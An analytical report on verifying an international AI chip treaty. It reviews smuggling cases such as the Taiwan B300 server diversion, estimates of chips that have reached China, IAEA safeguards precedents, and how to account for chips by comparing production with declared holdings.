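2. It ordered 130 servers through a distributor and declared that it would install them in rented space at a Taiwanese data centre.
3. The data centre had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. According to The Next Web (2026), an Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee took "unsuspecting" colleagues there and hid the fact that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space.
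4. The Nvidia manager reported that the inspection was complete, and Super Micro approved the sale.
5. The dealers sent 74 servers to China. The Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) puts 50 of them on a route through Indonesia and eight on a route through Japan and Hong Kong, while 16 went directly.
6. The last 56 were bound for a company in Japan, but Taiwanese customs officers detected irregularities and stopped them, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

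Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* quotes a trade publication's judgment that a regime meant to track every unit "was defeated from the inside". The regime was vulnerable because it relied on a single visit. An independent inspector who returned a month after delivery would have found most of the servers gone.

Prosecutors indicted nine people on August 24, 2026, eight for breach of trust and forgery and the ninth over money taken from the distributor. They are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants. The head of Flying Tiger, who allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the resales, is still at large. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

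High prices in China made the risk worthwhile for the dealers. The Next Web reports that a B300 server sells there for about $1 million, nearly double the American price. If a dealer pays $500,000 per server and loses only the goods when he is caught, the formula used for the tablet trader shows that he breaks even when 50 percent of his servers are seized. Customs stopped 56 of the 130 servers, or 43 percent. At these prices, a dealer who bought all 130 for $65 million and sold the remaining 74 for $74 million would have $9 million left for transport and bribes.

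The 74 servers contain a small share of the world's millions of accelerators. A standard B300 server holds eight accelerators, each more than twice as fast as an H100, so any one of the 74 would exceed the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

### What a perfect test would have found

Even if customs officers had a perfect test for genuine chips, every server in the Taiwan case would have passed it. According to *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026), the prosecutors allege false paperwork but no counterfeit hardware. The test would not have helped at the staged inspection either, because the colleagues were there to check a room before the servers arrived.

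In October 2025, the owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty to smuggling after he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. According to The Wire China, he had agreed to buy more than 7,000 of them from the computer maker Lenovo. Lenovo called the deal a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity.

The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a related charge against the owner of a New York technology company, whom agents arrested in December 2025. People working for him allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on accelerators in American warehouses with labels for a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the accelerators for export as generic computer parts. A chip relabeled this way is technically a counterfeit because the label misstates its maker,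 even though Nvidia made it and it works perfectly. An officer who opened a box and sent the chip a cryptographic challenge would have learned that it was an Nvidia accelerator and that the label was false.

That would have been enough to hold the shipment, but it would not have shown where the chips were going. The officer would also have needed a reason to open a box of cheap computer parts in the first place. And the smugglers could have left the labels alone and lied only about the buyer, as the defendants in the other cases allegedly did.

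| Case | What was allegedly false | Would a perfect test have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in Russian weapons | Usually the buyer or destination | No, the genuine parts would pass |
| Florida | The buyer and the destination | No |
| Thailand route | The buyer | No, and the seller never delivered any servers to test |
| Earthmade | The end users and destinations | No |
| Taiwan | The end user, the place of installation and the site inspection | No |
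| Relabelled accelerators | The buyers, the maker's name and the type of goods | Yes, if an officer had opened a box, but it would not have shown the destination |

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026), a proposal for checking a chip's location by radio, notes that the chips in diversions like these sent no reports themselves, and that investigators reconstructed what happened months or years later from shipping and payment records.

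### How many chips have reached China

These cases are a biased sample because prosecutors can only charge smugglers they know about. The sample probably overrepresents careless people and those who did business in the United States, where prosecutors could reach them. It may also make authentication look less useful than it is, because a smuggler who fooled inspectors with replicas without being caught would not appear in the table. Prosecutors allege the use of replicas in a separate case linked to Super Micro. The cases show that smugglers can divert genuine chips without forging any hardware, but not how often they do so.

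The same problem makes it hard to estimate the total:

chips smuggled = chips discovered ÷ share of smuggled chips that investigators discover

Nobody knows what share of smuggled chips investigators have found, so researchers have to look for other evidence of the total. 5,000 known chips would mean a total of 10,000 if investigators have found half of them, or 250,000 if they have found one in fifty.

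C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company records to study three ways in which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users:

- Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Little-known companies supplied them as part of much larger contracts.
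- Traders sent 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, has owners who may have ties to China.

The first two findings are direct evidence of diversion, but they involve only about $15 million worth of chips, a twentieth of the amount in the Earthmade indictment alone. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. That would exclude accelerators declared as generic computer parts. The Megaspeed figure is large, but it is indirect evidence, since a company can import chips and have Chinese owners without diverting anything.

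Other estimates rely on what dealers and industry insiders disclose. Citing sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. The number of chips this represents depends heavily on the price. $1 billion buys about 44,000 chips at the price the Houston smuggler agreed to pay, about $23,000 each, but only 8,000 at the Chinese price for B300 servers, which works out at $125,000 a chip.

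Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced a broader estimate for the Center for a New American Security in June 2025. They used reported deals and other indirect evidence to estimate that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to put much weight on the central figure, but even the low end of the range is 25 times the number of A100s that the Florida group allegedly exported.

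Both estimates cover only part of the period since the controls began, and neither is a count of the chips now in China. Adding up the annual figures would not produce that count, because some chips will have failed or left the country.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has disputed that smuggling is a serious problem. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and that one of its newest systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. The guilty plea in Houston five months later was evidence of diversion. The largest systems are too big to carry in a backpack, but smugglers can ship individual chips or ordinary servers as normal freight.

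*Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the company was calling unlawful diversion a losing proposition and strict compliance a priority. The company argues mainly that data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products. Withholding that support probably reduces the value of a smuggled chip. Still, Chinese buyers have been paying about double the American price for B300 servers, so they evidently expect to keep them running. Reuters found in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies specialised in repairing restricted Nvidia chips.

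Nvidia also objects to some proposed remedies. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches into chips because hackers could exploit them. This concern is reasonable for switches that disable a chip, but it applies less to a check that only reports the chip's location.

For now, Nvidia mostly relies on checking buyers before a sale. The checks worked in the Thailand-route case, where the chip's manufacturer could not verify the end user, and failed in Taiwan, where Nvidia's own manager allegedly vouched for the end user. EconoTimes reported that the company announced plans on November 30, 2026 for a compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board. The officer could make it harder for an employee to fake an inspection, but even an honest inspection before delivery can't show where the servers will be a year later.

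## Why a treaty worries about hidden genuine chips

The smugglers in these cases had to hide their chips from a government. Under a treaty, a government could be the one hiding chips, and it would have its own customs service and plenty of military bases where it could put a data centre. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

Authentication can't settle that suspicion, for the following reasons:

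1. A violator needs chips that work, so a fake accelerator is no use for forbidden training.
2. Nearly all such chips come from a few known makers.
3. Authentication acts only on chips that someone presents for examination.
4. A violator does not present hidden chips.

Authentication alone therefore cannot detect the violation. Even if an examiner reached the hidden chips, tests would almost certainly confirm that a known maker produced them. Each premise has hard cases, but it helps to know first what a treaty might require.

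### What the draft agreement requires

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues bans AI training runs that use more than 10^24 total operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would cover models that are already old.

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. The draft therefore has rules about holding chips as well as using them:

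- Each country has 120 days to find every "covered chip cluster" on its territory and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in computing power or the memory of 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second between them, or work together over a network.
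- Each country submits a register of these clusters, with the location, type and quantity of the chips and any serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
- A country that wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval, and inspectors may watch the move.
- Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction.
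- Factories that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips.

Companies would still own their chips. A firm with 100 chips might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The limit of 16 follows from how long a training run takes:

training time = operations in the run ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × operations per second of each)

An H100 running at half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers performs about 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them would reach 10^22 operations in a week but need two years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could finish a banned run of that size in 12 days, and 1,000 chips is less than 0.01% of the world's stock in January 2026.

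The number of chips that matters also falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, 37 hidden chips could do work that takes 1,000 today. The draft restricts research into such algorithms partly for this reason.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

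Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Owners of large clusters would declare what they own and how they use it, and inspectors would check that the declarations are both correct and complete. This comes down to four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Did the declared work follow the rules?
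- Did anyone use a declared cluster for undeclared work?
- Does anyone have an undeclared cluster, either in a building of its own or hidden inside a known data centre?

Inspectors have to answer all four, because a sensible violator will choose the route on which he is least likely to be caught:

probability of catching a violator ≈ the lowest probability of detection on any route

Suppose inspectors have a 95 percent chance of spotting a false description of declared work, a 90 percent chance of spotting undeclared work on a declared cluster, and a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster. A violator will hide a cluster, so the overall chance of detection is about 30 percent. Better authentication at the declared sites might raise the first figure to 99 percent, but the overall chance would still be about 30 percent.

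Under existing AI rules, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. None of them has an independent technical way to check that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These inspection agreements are modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

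Its objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or "for purposes unknown". The last phrase means that inspectors who find plutonium missing don't have to show that anyone is building a bomb. A chip treaty would benefit from the same rule, since inspectors may discover that 500 chips are missing but not know what they are being used for.

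The routine procedure works as follows:

1. The state sends the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material when the agreement begins.
2. It reports later changes, and periodically measures what it has.
3. Inspectors compare the reports with the state's records and take their own measurements.

Each step starts from the state's own list. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its declared nuclear research centre, checked the reactor fuel and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. In June 1991, inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment out of a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

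The fuel Iraq declared was real and the inspectors measured it correctly, but Iraq had not declared its enrichment programme. A more accurate test of the declared uranium would not have revealed the programme.

The 1972 text arguably covered hidden material already. It applies safeguards to "all" material in peaceful nuclear activities, and it allows special inspections at additional places if the state's information is inadequate. But routine inspections concentrated on what states had declared, and some states have since disputed the IAEA's authority to look for anything else. A chip treaty could avoid that dispute by explicitly granting the power to look for undeclared chips.

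In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, to help inspectors look for undeclared activities. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its uranium mines and some material that is exempt from ordinary safeguards. Inspectors may also visit more places, often on 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. The extra information makes omissions harder to hide. If a mine produces 100 tonnes of uranium and the state's other reports account for only 80, inspectors can ask about the rest.

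For a state with a full safeguards agreement, the IAEA (2022) now lists three things to detect, each of which has a counterpart for chips:

| What nuclear inspectors look for | The counterpart for chips |
|---|---|
| Diversion of declared material from declared sites | Someone removes chips from a declared data centre |
| Undeclared production or processing at declared sites | Someone uses declared chips for forbidden training |
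| Undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state | Someone runs a cluster that is on no list |

The IAEA accepts that it can't give absolute assurance and aims for "credible assurances" instead. A chip treaty could hardly promise more.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Nuclear material often takes the form of powder, liquid or gas, so inspectors have to weigh and sample it. They then calculate how much is missing:

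material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Each of these figures has a measurement error. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, a shortfall of 80 kilograms could be error alone, yet the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. This is why INFCIRC/153 requires inspectors to state the limits of accuracy along with the result.

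Chips can be counted one by one, as can some nuclear items such as sealed fuel assemblies. If a building should contain 10,000 chips and inspectors count 9,997, three are missing or somebody has miscounted, and a second count will show which. Correctness is therefore easier to check for chips than for most nuclear material.

Completeness is harder to verify for chips than for uranium enrichment in one way. Enrichment leaves tiny particles on walls and equipment that inspectors can swab long afterwards, but a server leaves no such trace in a room after its owner removes it.

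AI chips are easier to control than nuclear material in two other ways. Very few countries can make advanced chips, whereas many can mine uranium. Plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, but Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years, so a long-running secret project would need new chips.

The rules for small holdings differ too. INFCIRC/153 lets a state exempt up to a kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium from safeguards across the whole country. The draft AI agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to each cluster, so a country could lawfully contain thousands of clusters just below it. Linking 63 of them would break the agreement and give the violator about 1,000 H100-equivalents, but each building would look lawful on its own.

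### Which methods find which clusters

Scher and colleagues rate eleven methods by how much they would help find clusters of different sizes. The table gives their ratings for one country checking another, and a dash means they do not rely on the method at that size.

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
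| Tracking the supply chain | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Monitoring the black market | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
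| Paying owners to hand over or store chips | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – | – |
| Monitoring electricity use | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Tracking through chip firmware | – | – | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Sting operations | – | – | – | – |

None of the eleven methods tests whether a chip is genuine. Firmware tracking comes closest, because it would use the chip's security features to report its location, but owners could decline to install the firmware update.

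The ratings are judgements, and the one for mandatory reporting seems too high, because a government with a secret project will not report it. The reports would mainly be useful to compare with sales records and whistleblowers' accounts.

Methods that look for buildings or power lines don't work for small clusters, so searchers must rely on records and people. A country searching its own territory has more options. For example, its police can pose as chip dealers, and Scher and colleagues rate such stings as very useful for finding clusters of 100 or fewer. A foreign government that tried this would cause a diplomatic crisis.

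Baker and colleagues have less confidence in inspections and treat them, along with satellite images, as supplements, because a state could put a data centre underwater or spread its chips over many small sites. They put more weight on following each chip from manufacture to destruction, and on the large number of people who would have to keep the secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends following chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because better distributed training methods let several sites work as one.

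Under the timetable that Scher and colleagues propose, monitoring would begin on day 1 for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000, and by day 100 for those above 100. Finding the smallest covered clusters would take until the second year, even though the text of the agreement gives countries 120 days to find them all. A cluster of 99 H100-equivalents could finish a banned run in about four months, long before the search was due to end.

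### How a working chip becomes hidden

Chips can end up outside the monitored sites in several ways. The last column of the table shows what authentication would add if inspectors found such a chip by other means.

| How the chip became hidden | Is it in the registry? | What authentication would add |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner bought it before the agreement and never declared it | No, though the maker may have a sales record | Its identity, which may lead to the first buyer |
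| Someone diverted it between the factory and a declared site | Yes | Its identity, which leads to the last recorded holder |
| Someone took it out of a declared site | Yes | Its identity, which shows which site is a chip short |
| Its owner keeps it in an undeclared room of a known data centre | Perhaps | Its identity, if it has an entry |
| Its owner keeps it in a small cluster and secretly links the cluster to others | Not necessarily | Nothing that reveals the link |
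| An undeclared factory made it | No | Evidence that no known maker issued it |

In most rows authentication would help investigators trace a chip that somebody else had found.

### False labels on working chips

Some counterfeit accelerators, such as the relabelled "SANDKYAN" ones, work perfectly well for training, though an empty shell can't train anything. A worn chip sold as new can also be used for training until it fails.

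The premise that a treaty should guard against hidden genuine chips holds if "genuine" means that the chips work. A violator needs working chips, whatever is printed on them. Fakes are useful to him only as replicas in the building he shows to inspectors.

### Old chips and secret factories

Scher and colleagues point out that the AI chip supply chain was very narrow in 2025. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominated the special memory that AI chips need. This makes it fairly easy to find out who made a chip, but it doesn't make it easy to find out who has it now.

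Chips sold before the agreement are the largest difficulty. Governments could demand several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies, but the first buyer may have resold the chips or gone out of business. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The maker's records for many of those chips presumably end with a front company. Baker and colleagues also consider existing chips a challenge, but they think inspectors could perhaps verify the owners and locations of many of them retroactively.

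Old chips will still matter even if new and faster ones soon make up most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, as Scher and colleagues point out. If the world's stock doubles, 1,000 hidden H100s become half as large a share of it, but they can still finish a banned run in 12 days. The problem does shrink as old chips fail, so it should be worst in the first few years of a treaty.

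A chip from an undeclared factory would work like any other but would have no registry entry. An examiner who tested one would probably identify it immediately, because it would have no valid key from a known maker. Authentication is therefore much better for detecting such chips than diverted ones, but the violator would still have to give the examiner access to them.

A chip factory would be far harder to hide than a data centre. Making advanced chips requires lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and the draft agreement would monitor key inputs like these. A more realistic worry is a known factory that makes more chips than it reports. China has a growing chip industry, so a government that wanted hidden chips might also have influence over the people who count them. It would then be unsafe to assume that makers report honestly, and no test of an individual chip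 could solve that problem.

### Missing chips and misused ones

A chip can go missing without anyone breaking a rule. If a ship sinks with 1,000 accelerators on board, the registry will show 1,000 missing chips. But a government could also invent an accident or exaggerate its losses. A country that receives a million chips a year and falsely claims to lose one in a thousand on the way can build up 1,000 hidden chips in a year, enough for a 12-day banned run.

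INFCIRC/153 requires a state to report unusual losses of nuclear material without delay and allows a special inspection to verify the report. A chip treaty could do the same and keep lost chips on the register as missing. The draft agreement is already similarly cautious about broken chips, which count as working until someone has certified their destruction.

A violator may also present every chip for inspection. If he runs a forbidden training job in a declared data centre, the chips are in the right place and will pass any authenticity test, because the test doesn't depend on what program they are running. Authentication can't find this violation, even though no chips are hidden. Nuclear inspectors call this problem misuse. The IAEA gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates it to produce plutonium and takes it out again.

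To detect misuse, inspectors have to check what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that measure things like power use, so that inspectors can estimate how hard the chips have worked and compare this with the declared jobs:

unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours worked − chip-hours needed for the declared jobs

A data centre with 10,000 H100s can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4 percent of that. If the estimate of the chips' use is uncertain by 5 percent, the operator could fit in a banned run every month within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that external sensors are imprecise and suit situations where a small fraction of undeclared use would be tolerable. Under the draft agreement, the chips must stay switched off if inspectors can't verify their use well enough.

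### Chips that need permission to run

Authentication can check only the chips that someone presents, but a treaty could make hiding chips less worthwhile. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a licence. If each licence is valid for only one chip, the owner has to identify the chip to get one. The owner of a hidden chip would then have to either reveal it or leave it nearly useless.

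This is an exception to the argument, but a treaty probably could not rely on it soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that mechanisms of this general kind would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Older chips would remain a problem in the meantime. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and a government could spend far more. Whoever issues the licences could also shut down another country's data centres by refusing renewals, so states may not agree to the idea.

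A simpler measure is to set a deadline for chips to respond. Suppose the registry lists 10,000 chips at a site, and each must answer a cryptographic challenge once a month. If only 9,900 answer, inspectors know that 100 are missing or broken, and they can look up the serial numbers. Because all 9,900 replies are genuine, inspectors can detect the gap only by comparing the replies with the registry. For chips that were never registered, they would need another source for the expected number, such as the makers' production figures.

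## Counting production against known chips

Chip makers know how many accelerators they have produced, including the ones whose owners never declare them. Inspectors can start from that total and subtract every chip they can explain:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips verifiably destroyed − chips seen in declared sites

Suppose the makers have produced 1,000 chips. Inspectors have watched 50 of them being shredded and have counted 930 in declared data centres. The inspectors then know that 20 chips are missing, even if nobody has found a secret building.

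The calculation closely follows the one for nuclear material.

| Nuclear balance for one plant | Chip balance for the world |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, measured at the last inspection | Zero, if the count begins with the first AI chip |
| Additions, such as deliveries of fuel | Chips made |
| Removals, such as shipments to another plant | Chips verifiably destroyed |
| Closing stock, measured now | Chips seen in declared sites |

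A nuclear plant's material balance covers only declared material, so it could not have exposed Iraq's secret enrichment programme. The chip balance starts at the factory, before any owner can leave a chip off a list, so it can be used to check whether owners' lists are complete, provided that the makers report honestly.

A balance for a single country also has to add imports and subtract exports, and smuggling distorts both. The 74 servers that Taiwanese dealers allegedly sent to China would have held 592 accelerators. A careful count in Taiwan would have come up 592 short, while a count in China would have shown nothing wrong because nobody recorded the chips as imports. Inspectors therefore need figures from the countries that chips pass through as well as from the country they suspect.

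### What can go wrong in each figure

| Figure | A mistake that makes the gap too big | A mistake that makes the gap too small |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | A maker counts chips that it later scrapped | A maker leaves out some of its production |
| Chips destroyed | An owner threw dead chips away without a certificate | An owner has a certificate for chips he kept |
| Chips seen | Some chips are in a lorry or a warehouse | Inspectors count the same chip at two sites |

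Mistakes that shrink the gap between production and known chips are more dangerous, because they can hide working chips completely. But a gap that is too big also helps a violator, since 1,000 hidden chips are hard to notice among 200,000 that are missing only because of paperwork errors.

Outsiders can only estimate chip production. Epoch AI bases its estimates mostly on the makers' revenue and average prices, and most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. The makers' own records would be far more accurate, so a treaty would have to require makers to provide them.

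Records of destroyed chips are worse. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, which is reasonable when estimating the world's computing power because the stock is growing so fast that retirements hardly affect it. For inspectors, it would be a serious omission. If owners had destroyed 2 percent of a stock of 20 million chips, the balance would count those 400,000 chips as missing.

The count of chips in data centres is also too low because new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three to six months, only 12 to 16 million were running at that point. Inspectors who visited every working data centre would have found 20 to 40 percent of the total missing. Most of the missing chips would presumably have been in crates or at server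 factories. The cloud company CoreWeave alone had about 79,000 chips waiting for electricity, on Epoch AI's estimate. A treaty would therefore have to treat warehouses and server factories as declared sites too.

### The best public figures

Koopmanschap and Barten have used Epoch AI's data for a rough version of this count. They divide the enforcement of a chip treaty into three problems:

- **Preventing escape** means stopping violations at the sites that inspectors already monitor.
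- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition** means making sure that new chips go to monitored sites.
- **Detecting hidden capacity** means finding existing chips that are somewhere else.

They consider the first two technically solvable. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort, and governments could halt production of advanced chips because so few factories make them. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as treaties set lower limits, because smaller clusters are harder to find. Their analysis leaves out law and politics, which could easily defeat a plan to halt the world's chip production.

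These are the figures they use to judge how much could be hidden:

| | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 | 17% |

Epoch AI has also identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total, or 3 million.

Koopmanschap and Barten call all of these "chips", but the figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure is the best test. Epoch AI's sales table lists about 3 million physical chips of the types sold to Chinese customers. Half of them are Nvidia H20s, which count for only 0.15 of an H100 each, so the total is just under 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That fits the 1.12 million in the table above, while the physical count is nearly three times that. The two units are easy to confuse because the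 same sales table happens to list about 20.7 million physical chips in total.

The figures are also a year old, since Epoch AI's ownership data end in December 2025. The stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate it would pass 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that "on the order of a million" of the 4.5 million that nobody has traced to a particular company are really unaccounted for. This is an informed guess, based on their judgment that investigators could trace much of the rest. It may be too low, as Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025.

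They treat the million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if the known owners still have their chips, because a government could also fill a secret data centre with chips from a company in the "traced" row, either by buying them quietly or by ordering the company to hand them over.

### Knowing the owner without knowing the place

The 15.7 million traced chips probably belong to seven companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 percent of the world's total, according to Epoch AI. Adding its estimates for xAI and CoreWeave brings the sum to 15.7 million.

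These counts are estimated from financial data, and nobody tracked the chips from the factory. Nvidia tells investors that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts estimate how much each of them spends. Epoch AI checks those estimates against the companies' capital spending and converts the shares into chips. For 2025, it raised Amazon's share of Nvidia's sales by one percentage point and lowered Google's by one to fit the latest evidence. This is sensible for a study of the industry, but the method can't detect smuggling on the scale of 5,000 chips from one company's order. Nvidia chips make up over 60 percent of the world's stock, so one percentage point of them is more than 120,000 H100-equivalents.

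Even a perfect list of owners would not show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Google has data centres on several continents and could keep the chips in any of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover location, and notes that American companies often build data centres abroad.

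The owner may not be the user either. The AI developer Anthropic gets much of its computing power from a campus in Indiana, where Amazon owns about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors who wanted to know how those chips were being used would need the owner's name, the address and the customer's name, but the ownership data include only the owner's name.

The ownership data would still save treaty inspectors a lot of time. If seven companies own 78 percent of the stock, inspectors could demand a list of sites from each and have addresses for most of the world's accelerators within weeks. They would then have to check the lists, and could spend the rest of their effort on the other 22 percent.

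### How accurate the count must be

An error of 1 percent would be excellent for an industry estimate. On 20.2 million H100-equivalents it amounts to 202,000, which is enough for 20 clusters of 10,000, or more than 12,000 clusters of 16. To rule out even one hidden cluster, the count would need to be this accurate:

largest tolerable error = size of the cluster ÷ total stock

Koopmanschap and Barten collect the limits from the treaty proposals, including the limit of 16 in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, limit how many operations a second a facility may perform. Each sets a lower limit, above which the owner needs a licence, and a higher one that nobody may exceed. The table converts these limits into cluster sizes using an H100's peak speed of about 2 × 10^15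 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If the proposals mean 16-bit numbers, the clusters are twice as large.

| Limit | Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | 0.00008%, or 1 in 1.3 million |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 50 | 0.00025%, or 1 in 400,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human*, licence | 500 | 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000 |
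| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 5,000 | 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | 50,000 | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 |

The number of chips needed to exceed a limit on the total operations in a training run depends on how long the violator is willing to wait. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban runs above 10^25 operations. About 320 H100s could finish such a run in a year, so the chip count could be off by no more than 1 in 63,000.

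Estimates based on revenue might eventually be good enough for the last row of the table, but the other rows need serial numbers. If the makers hand over a list of every chip they have made, inspectors can cross off each one they scan, leaving a list of the specific chips they have not scanned. This also prevents mistakes from cancelling out. Suppose inspectors count 500 chips twice in one data centre while 500 are missing from another. The totals will match, but the list will still contain 500 unscanned chips.

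Lawful small owners also complicate the count. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a university with one cluster of eight H100s doesn't have to declare it. If 1 percent of the world's chips are in clusters that small, 202,000 lawful chips will appear in the gap, and inspectors won't be able to tell them from hidden ones. A treaty could solve this by requiring small owners to register their chips but not to move them to a monitored site.

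### Using the gap to direct a search

Imagine that inspectors have a list of 30,000 missing chips that makers sold in one country. They could narrow the search as follows:

1. They remove the chips with an ordinary explanation, such as 6,000 that are in a customs warehouse.
2. They group the other 24,000 by last recorded buyer, and find that one trading company bought 18,000 of them.
3. They ask the company where the chips are and compare its answer with delivery and payment records.
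4. If it has no good answer, they look for buildings that could hold up to 18,000 chips.

The number matters in the last step because it determines which methods are worth trying. Koopmanschap and Barten compare clusters of three sizes, assuming that nobody has tried to hide them:

| H100-equivalents | Electricity | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building of that size |
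| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small enough for a shipping container, with nothing distinctive |

Satellite images can therefore reveal data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one test, a program that searched such images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

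Electricity records have a similar limit. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, so inspectors could examine each one. At 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, along with millions of other businesses that use about as much power.

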